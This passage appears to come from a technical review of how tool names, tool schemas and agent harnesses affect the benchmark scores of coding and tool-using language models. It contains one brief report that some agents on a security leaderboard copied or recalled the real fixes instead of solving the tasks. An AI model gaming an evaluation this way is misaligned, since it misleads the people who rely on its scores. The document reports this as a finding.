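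With these names, Llama 3.1-8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time on the RoTBench benchmark, up from 58.1%. On another benchmark, MetaTool, its calls to non-existent tools fell by 80%. The effect was smaller in complete customer-service conversations, where such errors fell from 115 to 98 and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

These gains could come from clarity as well as familiarity, because the new names are often easier to understand. For example, PA-Tool changed `Figlet`, which turns text into large letters made of characters, to `ascii_converter`. Human judges preferred the new names about five times as often as the old ones. Lee and colleagues also had two people with software engineering backgrounds rename the MetaTool tools to be more intuitive. For Llama 3.1-8B, those names produced at least 80% of PA-Tool's improvement on every MetaTool subtask. For the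 smaller Llama 3.2-3B, they produced a third or less on two of the four subtasks, so clarity doesn't explain all of the gains.

A test with altered tool names gives better evidence that models rely on familiar-looking names. The descriptions stayed intact, but Llama 3.1-8B's score on RoTBench fell from 58.1% to 37.1% when the names contained small spelling changes and to 31.9% when they were reversed or random strings. Swapping the real names between tools, so that each tool had a misleading one, lowered the score only to 48.6%. If only the names' meaning mattered, misleading names should have lowered the score more than meaningless ones.

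It is less certain that the preference comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues showed that a model's proposals become more alike after repeated exposure to tool schemas, but that exposure could have happened at any stage, and the models they tested had probably learned some tool use in post-training. The best sign of a shared, earlier source is that names chosen by one company's model also work for another's. Llama 3.1-8B scored 69.6% on one MetaTool subtask with names from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.4% with its own names and 61.5% with the original ones. However, the new names would also help both models if they were simply clearer.

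Larger models depend less on such names. With PA-Tool, Llama 3.3-70B's score on RoTBench barely changed, going from 75.2% to 74.3%. GPT-4.1-mini still gained 12 points on MetaTool questions that need more than one tool.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples with the original tool names, then gave the tools PA-Tool's names. If fine-tuning had tied the model to the original names, its score should have fallen. On questions that need several tools, it rose from 82.8% to 89.9%, and on the other three subtasks it rose slightly or stayed the same. With twice as much training data, the new names helped on two subtasks and hurt on two. The fine-tuning used only a dozen or so examples per tool, and it evidently left the model's older preferences for names largely in place.

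## What coding agents lose when moved to another harness

Moving a coding agent to another harness can change the tool names, the arguments, the edit format, the system prompt, the syntax of a call and the rules for handling a long conversation, all at once. People make this move when they download an open model and run it in the coding agent they already use. The model can perform much worse after the move, but it is hard to tell which of the changes caused the loss.

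### Four trained models in four harnesses

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured these losses in *DCAS* using a program that translates messages between a harness and a model. The program lets Claude Code run another company's model while keeping its own prompt, tools and rules.

The evaluation covered four open models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, which various developers had fine-tuned on recorded agent runs, and the two base models they started from. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which takes its repair tasks from 12 Python projects and counts a fix as successful if the failing tests now pass and no others break.

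Most public training runs for coding agents come from OpenHands. Claude Code and OpenCode are terminal agents with a separate planning mode. The fourth harness, mini-swe-agent, is only about 100 lines long and has no tool-calling interface, so the model does everything with shell commands, including editing files. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
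|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 are trained versions of Qwen3-32B, and Nebius is a trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Three of the four scored less than half as well in mini-swe-agent as in OpenHands.

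### Unreadable calls and full context windows

SWE-Lego had the lowest score of any trained model because it writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser can't read. Most of its runs in OpenCode contained no readable action. Even if the model could identify the missing colon in `primes.py`, it could not open the file unless the parser could read its call. In mini-swe-agent, which differs from OpenHands at least as much as OpenCode does, the same model solved 37.6% of the tasks. A parser that recognised its calls would presumably recover much of the loss in OpenCode without retraining.

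SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because it could leave them too little room for input. Their developers had trained them on at most 32,768 tokens at a time, and Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000. If a request reserves all of that for the answer, only 768 tokens remain for the prompt and the conversation. Thangarajah and colleagues fixed this by rescaling how the models encode each token's position, so that the models could accept longer texts. The table gives the scores after this change. SERA's 33.4% in Claude Code may still partly reflect the rescaling, although SERA had handled 64,000 tokens well in its developers' own tests.

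A model can also fail in a harness because it looks for files in the wrong directory. *Nex-N1* (2025) tested several models on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. MiniMax M2 solved 64.5% of them in Claude Code and none in OpenHands, because it kept going to `/workspace` when its instructions said `/testbed`. It may well have learned that habit in training, but the habit concerns file locations, so changing the tool schema or edit format would not fix it.

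Codex is missing from the table because Thangarajah and colleagues couldn't get it to work with other models. Every request went through, but Codex froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch.

### Points lost and shares lost

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the gap between harnesses, because the base models' scores vary less. The base models' scores do vary less when measured in points. Qwen3-32B's best and worst scores are 21 points apart, compared with 28 to 44 points for its three trained versions.

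But a weak model has fewer points to lose. Suppose a harness is so awkward that any agent fails half of the tasks it would otherwise solve. A model that solves 50% elsewhere then loses 25 points, and one that solves 30% loses only 15, although the harness has affected both equally. Dividing each loss by the OpenHands score gives a different picture:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
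|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | −20% | −37% | −72% |
| SWE-Lego | −16% | −84% | −29% |
| SERA | −38% | −34% | −51% |
| Nex-N1 | +1% | −48% | −69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | +6% | +10% | −44% |
| Nebius | −7% | −28% | −59% |

Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its score in mini-swe-agent than any of its trained versions did. Across the three new harnesses, the trained versions lost a smaller share than Qwen3-32B in six of nine comparisons. So mini-swe-agent seems to be hard for models of this size whether or not they were trained on OpenHands runs.

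Nebius is better evidence for the authors' view. Its base model did slightly better in Claude Code and OpenCode than in OpenHands, while Nebius did worse in both. Nebius also scored 10 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code, while its base model scored about the same in each. Fine-tuning seems to have made this model more sensitive to its harness.

The OpenHands column is also the least reliable. Its scores for all four trained models and one of the base models were published elsewhere. Thangarajah and colleagues ran everything else themselves with a limit of 100 turns, whereas Nex-N1's developers allowed 150. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes recording the model's training runs in SWE-agent, another open harness, so the model's 54.2% may not come from OpenHands.

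Differences in set-up can affect scores as much as a change of harness. Thangarajah and colleagues measured 29.0% for Qwen3-32B in OpenHands, while *Nex-N1* reports 12.9% for the same model in its developers' own version of OpenHands. That 16-point gap is bigger than several of the losses in the first table. Developers also tend to publish scores from settings that suit their model, which would make any move to another harness look worse.

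For someone choosing a model, how it compares with its base matters more than how much it loses in another harness. Outside OpenHands, the trained models beat their base in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was SWE-Lego in the case where its calls were unreadable. Training added an average of 24 points in OpenHands and 14 points in the other three harnesses, so more than half of the benefit remained after the move. SWE-Lego gained more over its base in mini-swe-agent (30 points) than in OpenHands (24).

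Training without an agent harness can help too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on code repair in an "agentless" set-up, where a fixed procedure replaces the agent's own tool use, also raised the model's scores inside agent harnesses. A model can evidently learn something about repairing code that doesn't depend on the tool calls it later makes.

How well skills carry over may depend on the harness in which the model learned them. Thangarajah and colleagues cite the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, who found that models trained on OpenHands runs did poorly in SWE-agent, while models trained on SWE-agent runs did moderately well in OpenHands.

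### Are planning habits to blame?

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to planning. They distinguish explicit planning, where the model writes a plan before it changes anything, from implicit planning, the habits that guide it from turn to turn. These habits include how it divides the work, when it stops reading and starts editing, and what it does after a failure. On this view, a model trained in OpenHands learns habits that OpenHands encourages but that don't suit another harness.

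The authors argue partly by elimination. All four harnesses run the same basic loop, in which the model acts and then sees the result, so a model that can work in one should be able to work in the others. They consider planning the most visible remaining difference. But the harnesses also differ in their tool schemas, parsers and handling of long contexts, and the authors acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effects of planning from those of the other differences.

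They first asked two of the trained models to write a plan before starting. Nebius gained 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode, and Nex-N1 gained 2.0 and 1.8. These gains are small compared with the losses. Nex-N1 had scored 24 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands. It gained about as much in Claude Code, where it had lost nothing, so planning probably improved its performance in general rather than helping it adapt to an unfamiliar harness.

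Gains this small could also be noise. When Shen and colleagues repeated 78 experiments of this kind three times each, the standard deviation of the scores was typically 1.2 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. But all four gains are in the same direction, which makes pure chance less likely.

#### Plans from stronger models

The next experiment kept Claude Code and the model that edits the code fixed, and changed only who wrote the plan. The editing model was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B:

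| Source of the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The same model | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two Opus figures come from settings in which different models handle Claude Code's internal calls. Sonnet's plans raised the score by 15 points, and Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that this is more than the 8.4 points SWE-Lego lost when it moved to Claude Code. Several other losses were larger, such as Nebius's 29 points in mini-swe-agent.

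More importantly, a good plan can contain the answer. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before the other model began, but it couldn't change anything. For `primes.py`, it might have written "add a colon at the end of line 19". That would help a weaker model in any harness, including the one it was trained in. Testing the planning explanation would require checking whether plans help more in an unfamiliar harness than in a familiar one, but the experiment used only Claude Code.

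#### Training on plans

Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 576 successful Claude Code runs by a larger model, GLM-4.7. They trained one version on only the planning phase of each run and another on both planning and editing. Without writing a plan at test time, the planning-only version solved 53.8% of the tasks in Claude Code and the other version solved 52.8%, up from 42.8%. When they wrote a plan first, they solved 53.2% and 55.8%, respectively.

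The paper concludes that planning data alone can teach a model implicit planning habits, since the first version improved by 11 points without writing any plan. But that version could also have learned Claude Code's tool schemas from the same data. The 576 runs produced 14,162 training samples for the planning phase, or about 25 turns per run, and most of those turns presumably searched or read files with Claude Code's tools. The first version also saw hundreds of examples of a stronger model investigating bugs. The paper lists several missing controls, such as training on the editing phase alone or on deliberately bad plans.

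The last experiment moved the second version to other harnesses:

| Harness | No plan, before training | No plan, after | Own plan, before | Own plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

The reported gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent are for the trained model with a plan over the untrained model without one. When neither model had a plan, training added 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent.

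OpenCode benefited less than mini-swe-agent, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. If planning habits had carried over, OpenCode should have benefited more, because it has a planning mode like Claude Code's and mini-swe-agent has none. The earlier scores also fit the hypothesis poorly, since Nex-N1 did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands but only about half as well in OpenCode.

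This table is nonetheless the best evidence in the paper that fine-tuning ties a model to a harness. One team ran the same model in the same harnesses before and after training, so the comparison doesn't rely on published scores. The model did 3.2 points better in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training, and 5.2 points worse afterwards. This 8.4-point swing towards Claude Code, the training harness, is about three and a half times what run-to-run noise would typically produce. The model improved in every harness, by a lot in the one it trained in and by a little in the others.

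In a newer version of Claude Code with updated tool schemas, the trained model scored 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one, slightly more than in the version it had trained on. The untrained model wasn't run in the newer version, so we can't rule out that the update made the tasks easier.

### One large model in eight configurations

The models in those experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. DeepSeek tested a much larger one, with 552 billion parameters, and found smaller differences. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the model's scores in eight configurations from six families of harness, with the same tasks and sampling settings throughout. DeepSWE is a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of complete jobs in a terminal.

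| Harness | Named as used in training | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

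Between its best and worst harnesses, the model lost 8.7 points on DeepSWE, or 12% of its score, and 6.5 points on Terminal-Bench, or 7%. Most losses among the smaller models were far larger. The DeepSWE loss is about the same as the 8.2 points the model lost on that benchmark when DeepSeek lowered its reasoning effort from 100 to 25. Even in its worst harness, the model scored 11 points higher on DeepSWE than DeepSeek's previous Flash model, which scored 54.4%.

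DeepSeek concludes that the model's skill doesn't depend on the conventions of one harness. That seems right, but the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar harnesses, because DeepSeek had used most of the tested harnesses in reinforcement learning. It trained the model in several versions of Claude Code, and in OpenCode, Pi and its own harness.

The model got its best DeepSWE score in mini-SWE and nearly its worst in Codex, the two harnesses that DeepSeek doesn't name as part of the training. But mini-SWE was hardly new to the model, since it offers a single tool for shell commands, as does the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's harness. Codex may be the only test of an unfamiliar interface, and DeepSeek adapted its tool schemas for that test. The model did just as badly in OpenCode, where it had trained, so something other than unfamiliarity could explain the Codex score.

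The DeepSeek model did best in simple harnesses, while both small base models did worst in mini-swe-agent. A stronger model may need less help from specialised tools, or DeepSeek's extensive training with a single shell tool may explain the difference. Thangarajah and colleagues note that a strong frontier model can solve more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, which fits the first explanation.

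DeepSeek also compared four versions of Claude Code. Scores ranged from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench, so updating the harness changed scores much less than switching to another one.

### Better scores outside the maker's harness

Several models do better in another harness than in their maker's own on *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard from the software security company Endor Labs. If training tied a model to its maker's harness, GPT-5.5 should do best in Codex and Claude in Claude Code. The leaderboard's 200 tasks come from real vulnerability fixes. An agent has to write missing code in a large project, and the benchmark checks whether the code works and whether it is secure.

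In April 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks in Cursor but only 61.5% in Codex, according to Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*. Claude Opus 4.7 got 91.1% in Cursor and 87.2% in Claude Code. Endor Labs later found that some agents had copied or remembered the real fixes instead of working them out. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, gives corrected scores for these and other models, and Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, adds a newer one:

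| Model | In Cursor | In its maker's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 62.6% (Codex) | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 78.2% (Claude Code) | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 76.5% (Claude Code) | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 73.7% (Claude Code) | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 59.8% (Claude Code) | 12.8 |

Endor Labs ran each combination once per task, so the standard error of each difference is roughly 4 points. The gaps for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are too large to be chance, but the gap for Opus 4.7 could be. GPT-5.5's security scores differed less, at 24.0% in Cursor and 22.4% in Codex.

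In February 2026, Endor Labs tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in two harnesses that Google didn't make. The model wrote working code for 44.1% of the tasks in Claude Code and 27.9% in Cursor, so Cursor isn't the better harness for every model.

These results provide very little evidence about edit formats. Cursor matches its editing tool to the model, so GPT-5.5 presumably wrote patches in both harnesses and Claude wrote string replacements in both. GPT-5.5 may have done better in Cursor because of Cursor's prompts, search tools or context management, while still using the kind of edit it knew best.

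Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but at least one other combination of model and harness solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, so Plate suspects a weakness in the harness. In those 16 cases, the agents produced incorrect code, often adding a security check without connecting it properly to the rest of the program. However, the 30 tasks can't explain the whole 26-point gap, which would be about 50 of the 200 tasks.

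Fable 5's failures in Claude Code were also mostly due to incomplete code, but Compagna traced one of them to a rule of the harness. The task was to stop a file store in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, from reaching files outside its own directory. Fable 5's first draft checked every route to the files, but Claude Code rejected the write because the model hadn't yet read the file it was changing. When the model rewrote the code, it left out one of the checks.

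## Wrong action or wrongly written call?

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar harness may have picked the wrong action, or it may have picked the right one but written a call that the harness rejects. Both failures lower a benchmark score in the same way. The rejected edits that Ronacher found in Pi were the second kind, because the quoted code was correct and strict mode removed the fault, but few failures are this easy to classify.

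In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) presented the same tools to models in up to 32 ways, without changing the tasks or what any action does. To count failures caused by wrongly written calls, they measured how much better the models did when invalid calls to the right action were treated as valid.

### One thermostat tool in four forms

Most of the study uses simulated devices and apps, such as a thermostat, a calendar and a car's navigation system. The thermostat tool takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. To heat the upstairs to 21 degrees, a model has to write one of the following, depending on the tool schema it receives (the notation is simplified and the handle `t1` is invented):

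```
native       set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

merged       execute(operation="set_thermostat",
                     set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
                     set_thermostat::mode="heat",
                     set_thermostat::temperature=21)

split        set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)

transaction  begin_set_thermostat()        (returns the handle t1)
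             set_set_thermostat_zone(txn_id="t1", zone="upstairs")
             set_set_thermostat_mode(txn_id="t1", mode="heat")
             set_set_thermostat_temperature(txn_id="t1", temperature=21)
             commit_set_thermostat(txn_id="t1")
```

The merged schema puts all 13 heating tools behind a single tool called `execute`. The split schema builds the mode into the tool's name, so five tools replace the original one. In the transaction schema, every call after the first has to repeat the handle, and the thermostat doesn't change until the last call.

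Liu and colleagues use nine kinds of rewriting, which they call operators:

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Merge | Combines several tools and moves the choice between them into an argument |
| Split | Divides one tool by the value of an argument |
| Nest arguments | Puts a tool's arguments inside an object |
| Rename | Adds a prefix to tool names or replaces them with codes such as `fn_1748c5` |
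| Strip descriptions | Removes the explanatory text |
| Reorder arguments | Lists the arguments in another order |
| Transaction | Spreads one action over an opening call, a call for each argument and a closing call |
| Reference resolution | Requires a first call that turns a value, such as "upstairs", into a handle |
| Schema discovery | Hides the tools' arguments until the model asks for them |

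A program translates each call back into the native action, meaning the original operation and its arguments. Before testing any models, Liu and colleagues ran the correct calls for each schema through this program to confirm that they produced the same actions and final state. They found three bugs in about 50,000 checks.

Each of the 2,748 tasks is a single request that needs one to six native actions. A model succeeds only if it carries out exactly the right actions. If it makes an off-schema call, it receives an error message and can try again.

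Liu and colleagues wrote the tools themselves, so none of the models was trained on the native schema. A model that does worse with another schema therefore hasn't lost a format it practised. It may still have learned general habits from the way tools usually look, and the experiment can reveal those.

### From complete failure to 97%

Nine open models were tested on all 32 schemas, and two closed ones, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, were tested on 13. Success ranged from zero to 97% depending only on the schema. Each closed model scored 32 points higher on its best schema than on its worst. With this many tasks, the standard error of a score is at most about one point, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

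Merging each device's tools into one cost the open models a median of 19 points. The damage depended on the model and on how the merged tool took its arguments. The flat arrangement is the one shown above. The nested arrangement names the operation and puts the arguments in one shared object, and the union arrangement has a separate object for each operation, of which the model fills in one. These are the changes in points for six of the models:

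| Model | Native score | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

The choice of tools to merge matters too. When the study merged all 168 operations into 12 tools, grouping related operations beat random grouping by 6 to 46 points for seven of eight models. Giving the groups meaningful names added at most 10 points.

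Splitting tools did little harm, even when it produced ten times as many tools. Nesting the arguments of an ordinary tool, removing descriptions or reordering arguments changed each open model's score by at most 4 points. Replacing names with meaningless codes lowered scores by at most 3 points, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 54% to 27%. The other models could evidently find the right tool from either its description or an informative name.

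The two closed models had the most trouble with schemas that list every device's operations at once. One of these schemas adds a prefix to each tool name, but the prefix isn't the cause. In a check, Qwen3-4B scored 71% on the same long list without prefixes and 70% with them.

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on existing benchmarks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), merging the tools cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to about 6%, whereas the same model lost only 1 point to flat merging in the simulated world. The two settings differ in their tasks and in how they handle errors. In the benchmark runs, the software dropped off-schema calls without telling the model, so it had no chance to correct them. A model's apparent robustness in one harness may therefore depend on that harness's error messages.

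### Counting right actions in invalid calls

Liu and colleagues measured how often a model chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. They ran each schema again under lenient rules, which allow an off-schema call to run as the native action it decodes to. For example, if the thermostat must be set through `execute` and the model calls `set_thermostat` directly, the call is rejected under the normal rules but changes the temperature under the lenient ones. The schema-form gap is the success rate under the lenient rules minus the success rate under the normal rules.

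The gap is largest for fully merged tools in the flat arrangement:

| Model | Points lost to merging | Schema-form gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | 2 or less |

Qwen3-30B-A3B clearly chose the right operation in nearly all the tasks it lost. Most of the rejected calls put the operation's name where the merged tool's name belonged. The model didn't need to have learned the operation's name in training, because the merged schema lists it. It had probably learned from other tools that each function has its own name, and it applied that convention here.

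Gemma-4-12B's gap was tiny because the model got stuck in a loop without carrying out any action, so there was nothing to execute under the lenient rules. It lost only 3 points on the same tasks with the union arrangement, so the tiny gap isn't evidence that it didn't know what to do. A large schema-form gap is therefore good evidence that a model knows the right action, but a small one is weak evidence about what it knows.

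Leniency can also hurt performance. When the study merged each device's tools but exposed all the devices at once, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points lower under the lenient rules. A rejection gives the model a chance to revise the call, whereas a lenient harness executes whatever the call decodes to, even when the action is wrong.

The study also automatically sorts every failed attempt into one of seven types. The agent may loop until it runs out of turns, mishandle a transaction, get stuck after a rejected call, pick a tool from the wrong group, do too little, do too much, or use a wrong value. In failed attempts with merged tools, agents mostly got stuck after a rejected call, and with transactions they mostly mishandled the transaction handles. With schema discovery, they mostly used wrong values in calls that ran without an error, so a harness that only logs errors would miss these failures.

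These labels are approximate. Liu and colleagues had three language models label 150 failures without seeing the automatic labels. At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the cases. When the automatic label was one of the five types the models could recognise from what they saw, it matched the majority label 77% of the time.

Some failures fit neither category. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol 97% of the time on simple instructions that each needed one operation, but it succeeded only 28% of the time on the real tasks, which usually need several actions. The model could follow the protocol but couldn't keep following it through longer tasks.

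### Telling the model about the format

If a model knows the action and only gets the form wrong, a short explanation might be enough. Liu and colleagues added one sentence about the calling convention to the prompt, or used constrained decoding to force a valid first call. Later calls were free in both cases. These are the success rates of Qwen3-4B:

| Schema | No help | One-sentence instruction | Valid first call forced |
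|---|---|---|---|
| Fully merged | 36% | 64% | 65% |
| Schema discovery | 7% | 52% | 9% |
| Transaction | 28% | 34% | 17% |

For merged tools, either remedy recovered about 28 of the 41 lost points. Forcing the first call raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7% to 74% and Gemma-4-12B from zero to 50%, so Gemma could choose the right actions in at least half of the tasks. One valid call may help with the rest of the task because the model can imitate it, just as a model in Cursor may imitate edits that another model left in the transcript.

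Neither remedy helped much with transactions. Even the explicit instruction to read the handle, repeat it exactly and close every transaction added at most 10 points for any model. Forcing a valid first call made Qwen3-4B worse. It also lowered the newer Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12 points on merged tools, which that model had handled well without help.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Forcing calls to follow the schema shows how many invalid calls had the right content. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), doing this through constrained decoding raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. So about a third of the calls it made valid had only formatting errors, and the rest also had the wrong content. Llama and Mistral models that already always wrote valid calls did not improve.

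The benefit is larger when a model often invents tool names. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, limiting Qwen2.5-7B to the names in the schema raised its accuracy on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%. Results were mixed on MetaTool, which includes questions that none of the tools can answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a model forced to choose from a list of tool names cannot answer that no tool fits. It may then send a legal question to a weather service.

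A weak model can replace invalid calls with useless ones. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model with 0.5 billion parameters the same information about its tools either as prose or as formal schemas. The schemas cut invalid calls from 5.39 to 3.72 per run, but valid calls that made no progress rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The agent had seven steps per run on average, so it used nearly every step it saved on something unproductive. It solved no tasks in either condition. This result comes from only one tiny model on eight tasks, but it shows what happens when an agent writes more of its calls correctly and still doesn't know what to do.

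### Repairing calls after a tool has changed

A harness can send bad calls back with a good explanation instead of preventing them. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested this on tools whose interface had changed after release. They renamed or reordered arguments, put promotional language or outdated examples in descriptions, and added tools with similar descriptions.

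Their repair layer checks each call against the current schema. If a call is invalid, the layer shows the model the call, the exact errors and the tool's current definition, and prompts it for a corrected call to the same tool. If the model left out the tool's name, the layer first prompts it to choose from the available tools.

They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations from DICE-Bench, in which the needed information is scattered through a group chat, and on 200 BFCL tasks. The comparison includes two simpler ways of trying again:

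| Qwen3.5-9B after the changes | DICE-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Told that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Full repair | 81.3% | 79.5% |

A second attempt alone isn't enough, so most of the gain comes from the specific errors and the tool definition. In the main runs, the layer recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-Bench tasks that the model had solved before the changes and failed after them, and 33 of 45 on BFCL. It broke none of the tasks that were already right. It also fixed 10 DICE-Bench tasks and 12 BFCL tasks that the model had failed even with the original tools, so part of the improvement is unrelated to the changed interfaces.

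Two of the unrecovered DICE-Bench calls were valid but contained a wrong value, which a schema check can't detect. Most of the unrecovered BFCL calls still lacked a required argument after the repair. How well the method works also depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often named no tool, and the layer recovered only 1 of its 11 failures. The layer had little to recover for GPT-4o-mini, since the changes lowered its score only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

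Repairing Qwen3.5-9B's calls increased token use by about a third on DICE-Bench and nearly half on BFCL. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate an average delay of 3.5 seconds per task on BFCL.

Renaming had little effect on DICE-Bench scores either. Changing only the argument names and their order lowered the score by 0.7 points, and changing only the descriptions lowered it by 1.3. Adding one extra tool lowered it by 4.7, almost as much as all the changes together. Each conversation originally had only one tool, so the model now had to choose between two.

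After all the changes, 20 of the 22 failures were invalid or incomplete calls and the other two had wrong values, so the model rarely made a well-formed call to the wrong tool. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the damage to confusion between tools, but having two similar tools seems to have disrupted how the model wrote the call as well as which tool it chose.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence from real software. It tests agents on several versions of 123 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Agents did much worse on versions with added or modified tools, while removing redundant tools or arguments had little effect.

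### When the file changes after the edit

An edit can fail even though the model picked the right action and wrote it in a format it knows well. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* describes a coding agent for JetBrains IDEs. About 13% of the agent's string replacements failed, compared with less than 1% of its calls to read or search files. In 77% of the failures, the text the agent tried to replace wasn't in the file.

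Sweep traced many of these failures to spaces that Claude tends to leave on otherwise blank lines. JetBrains editors remove these spaces when they save a file, so when Claude later quoted its own code with the spaces included, the exact match failed. This happened even though Claude was using string replacement, the format it was trained on.

The fix is to remove the spaces from Claude's new code before inserting it, and from the copy of the call in the conversation history, so that Claude sees the same text as in the file. The failure rate fell from 13% to 8%. About 10 of the original 13 points came from text that wasn't found, so the fix removed about half of those errors if they account for the whole improvement. The fix can't help when Claude misremembers code or when the user changes the file before the edit.

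Sweep chose not to tell Claude to stop writing the spaces, arguing that formatting rules make Claude's answers worse. The evidence for this is thin, just two short programs, one written with the rule and one without. A better reason is that Claude can follow such instructions less reliably in long conversations, whereas the harness removes the spaces every time.

### Why renaming is cheap here and ruinous elsewhere

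Most of the open models lost 3 points or less when Liu and colleagues gave tools meaningless names. But some agents' scores in an online shop fell almost to zero after Gu and colleagues renamed two actions. The difference probably lies in what the models had been trained on. Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose models on tools that the researchers had invented. If `set_thermostat` becomes `fn_1748c5`, a general-purpose model has no strong habit of writing the old name, so it reads the description and copies the new name.

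The shopping agents had practised the same few names over and over, and some kept writing them even after an error message. A rename is a small change in itself, but it hurts performance when training has made the old name almost automatic.

A model that does well with renamed tools may therefore still have habits from training. Qwen3-30B-A3B coped with meaningless names but lost 70 points when the name of the operation moved from the function's name to an argument. A test that only renames tools would miss this dependence on the structure of the call.

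### Harder schemas and unfamiliar ones

Two schemas that are equivalent to a program can differ in how easy they are for a model to use. In the nested example that Liu and colleagues print, the shared object lists the arguments of all the heating operations without showing which arguments belong to which operation, whereas the native schema shows this for each tool. This may be why nested merging hurt every model, including the newest. The nested arrangement is not unusual, since JSON-RPC, a widely used protocol for calling functions on another computer, has the same structure.

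The extra calls would also make tasks harder for a model, whatever it had trained on. An average task needs 2.8 native actions with 2.4 arguments each. A transaction takes one call to open, one for each argument and one to close, so the same task takes about 12 calls. If a model gets each call right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 94% of tasks with 2.8 calls but only 78% with 12.

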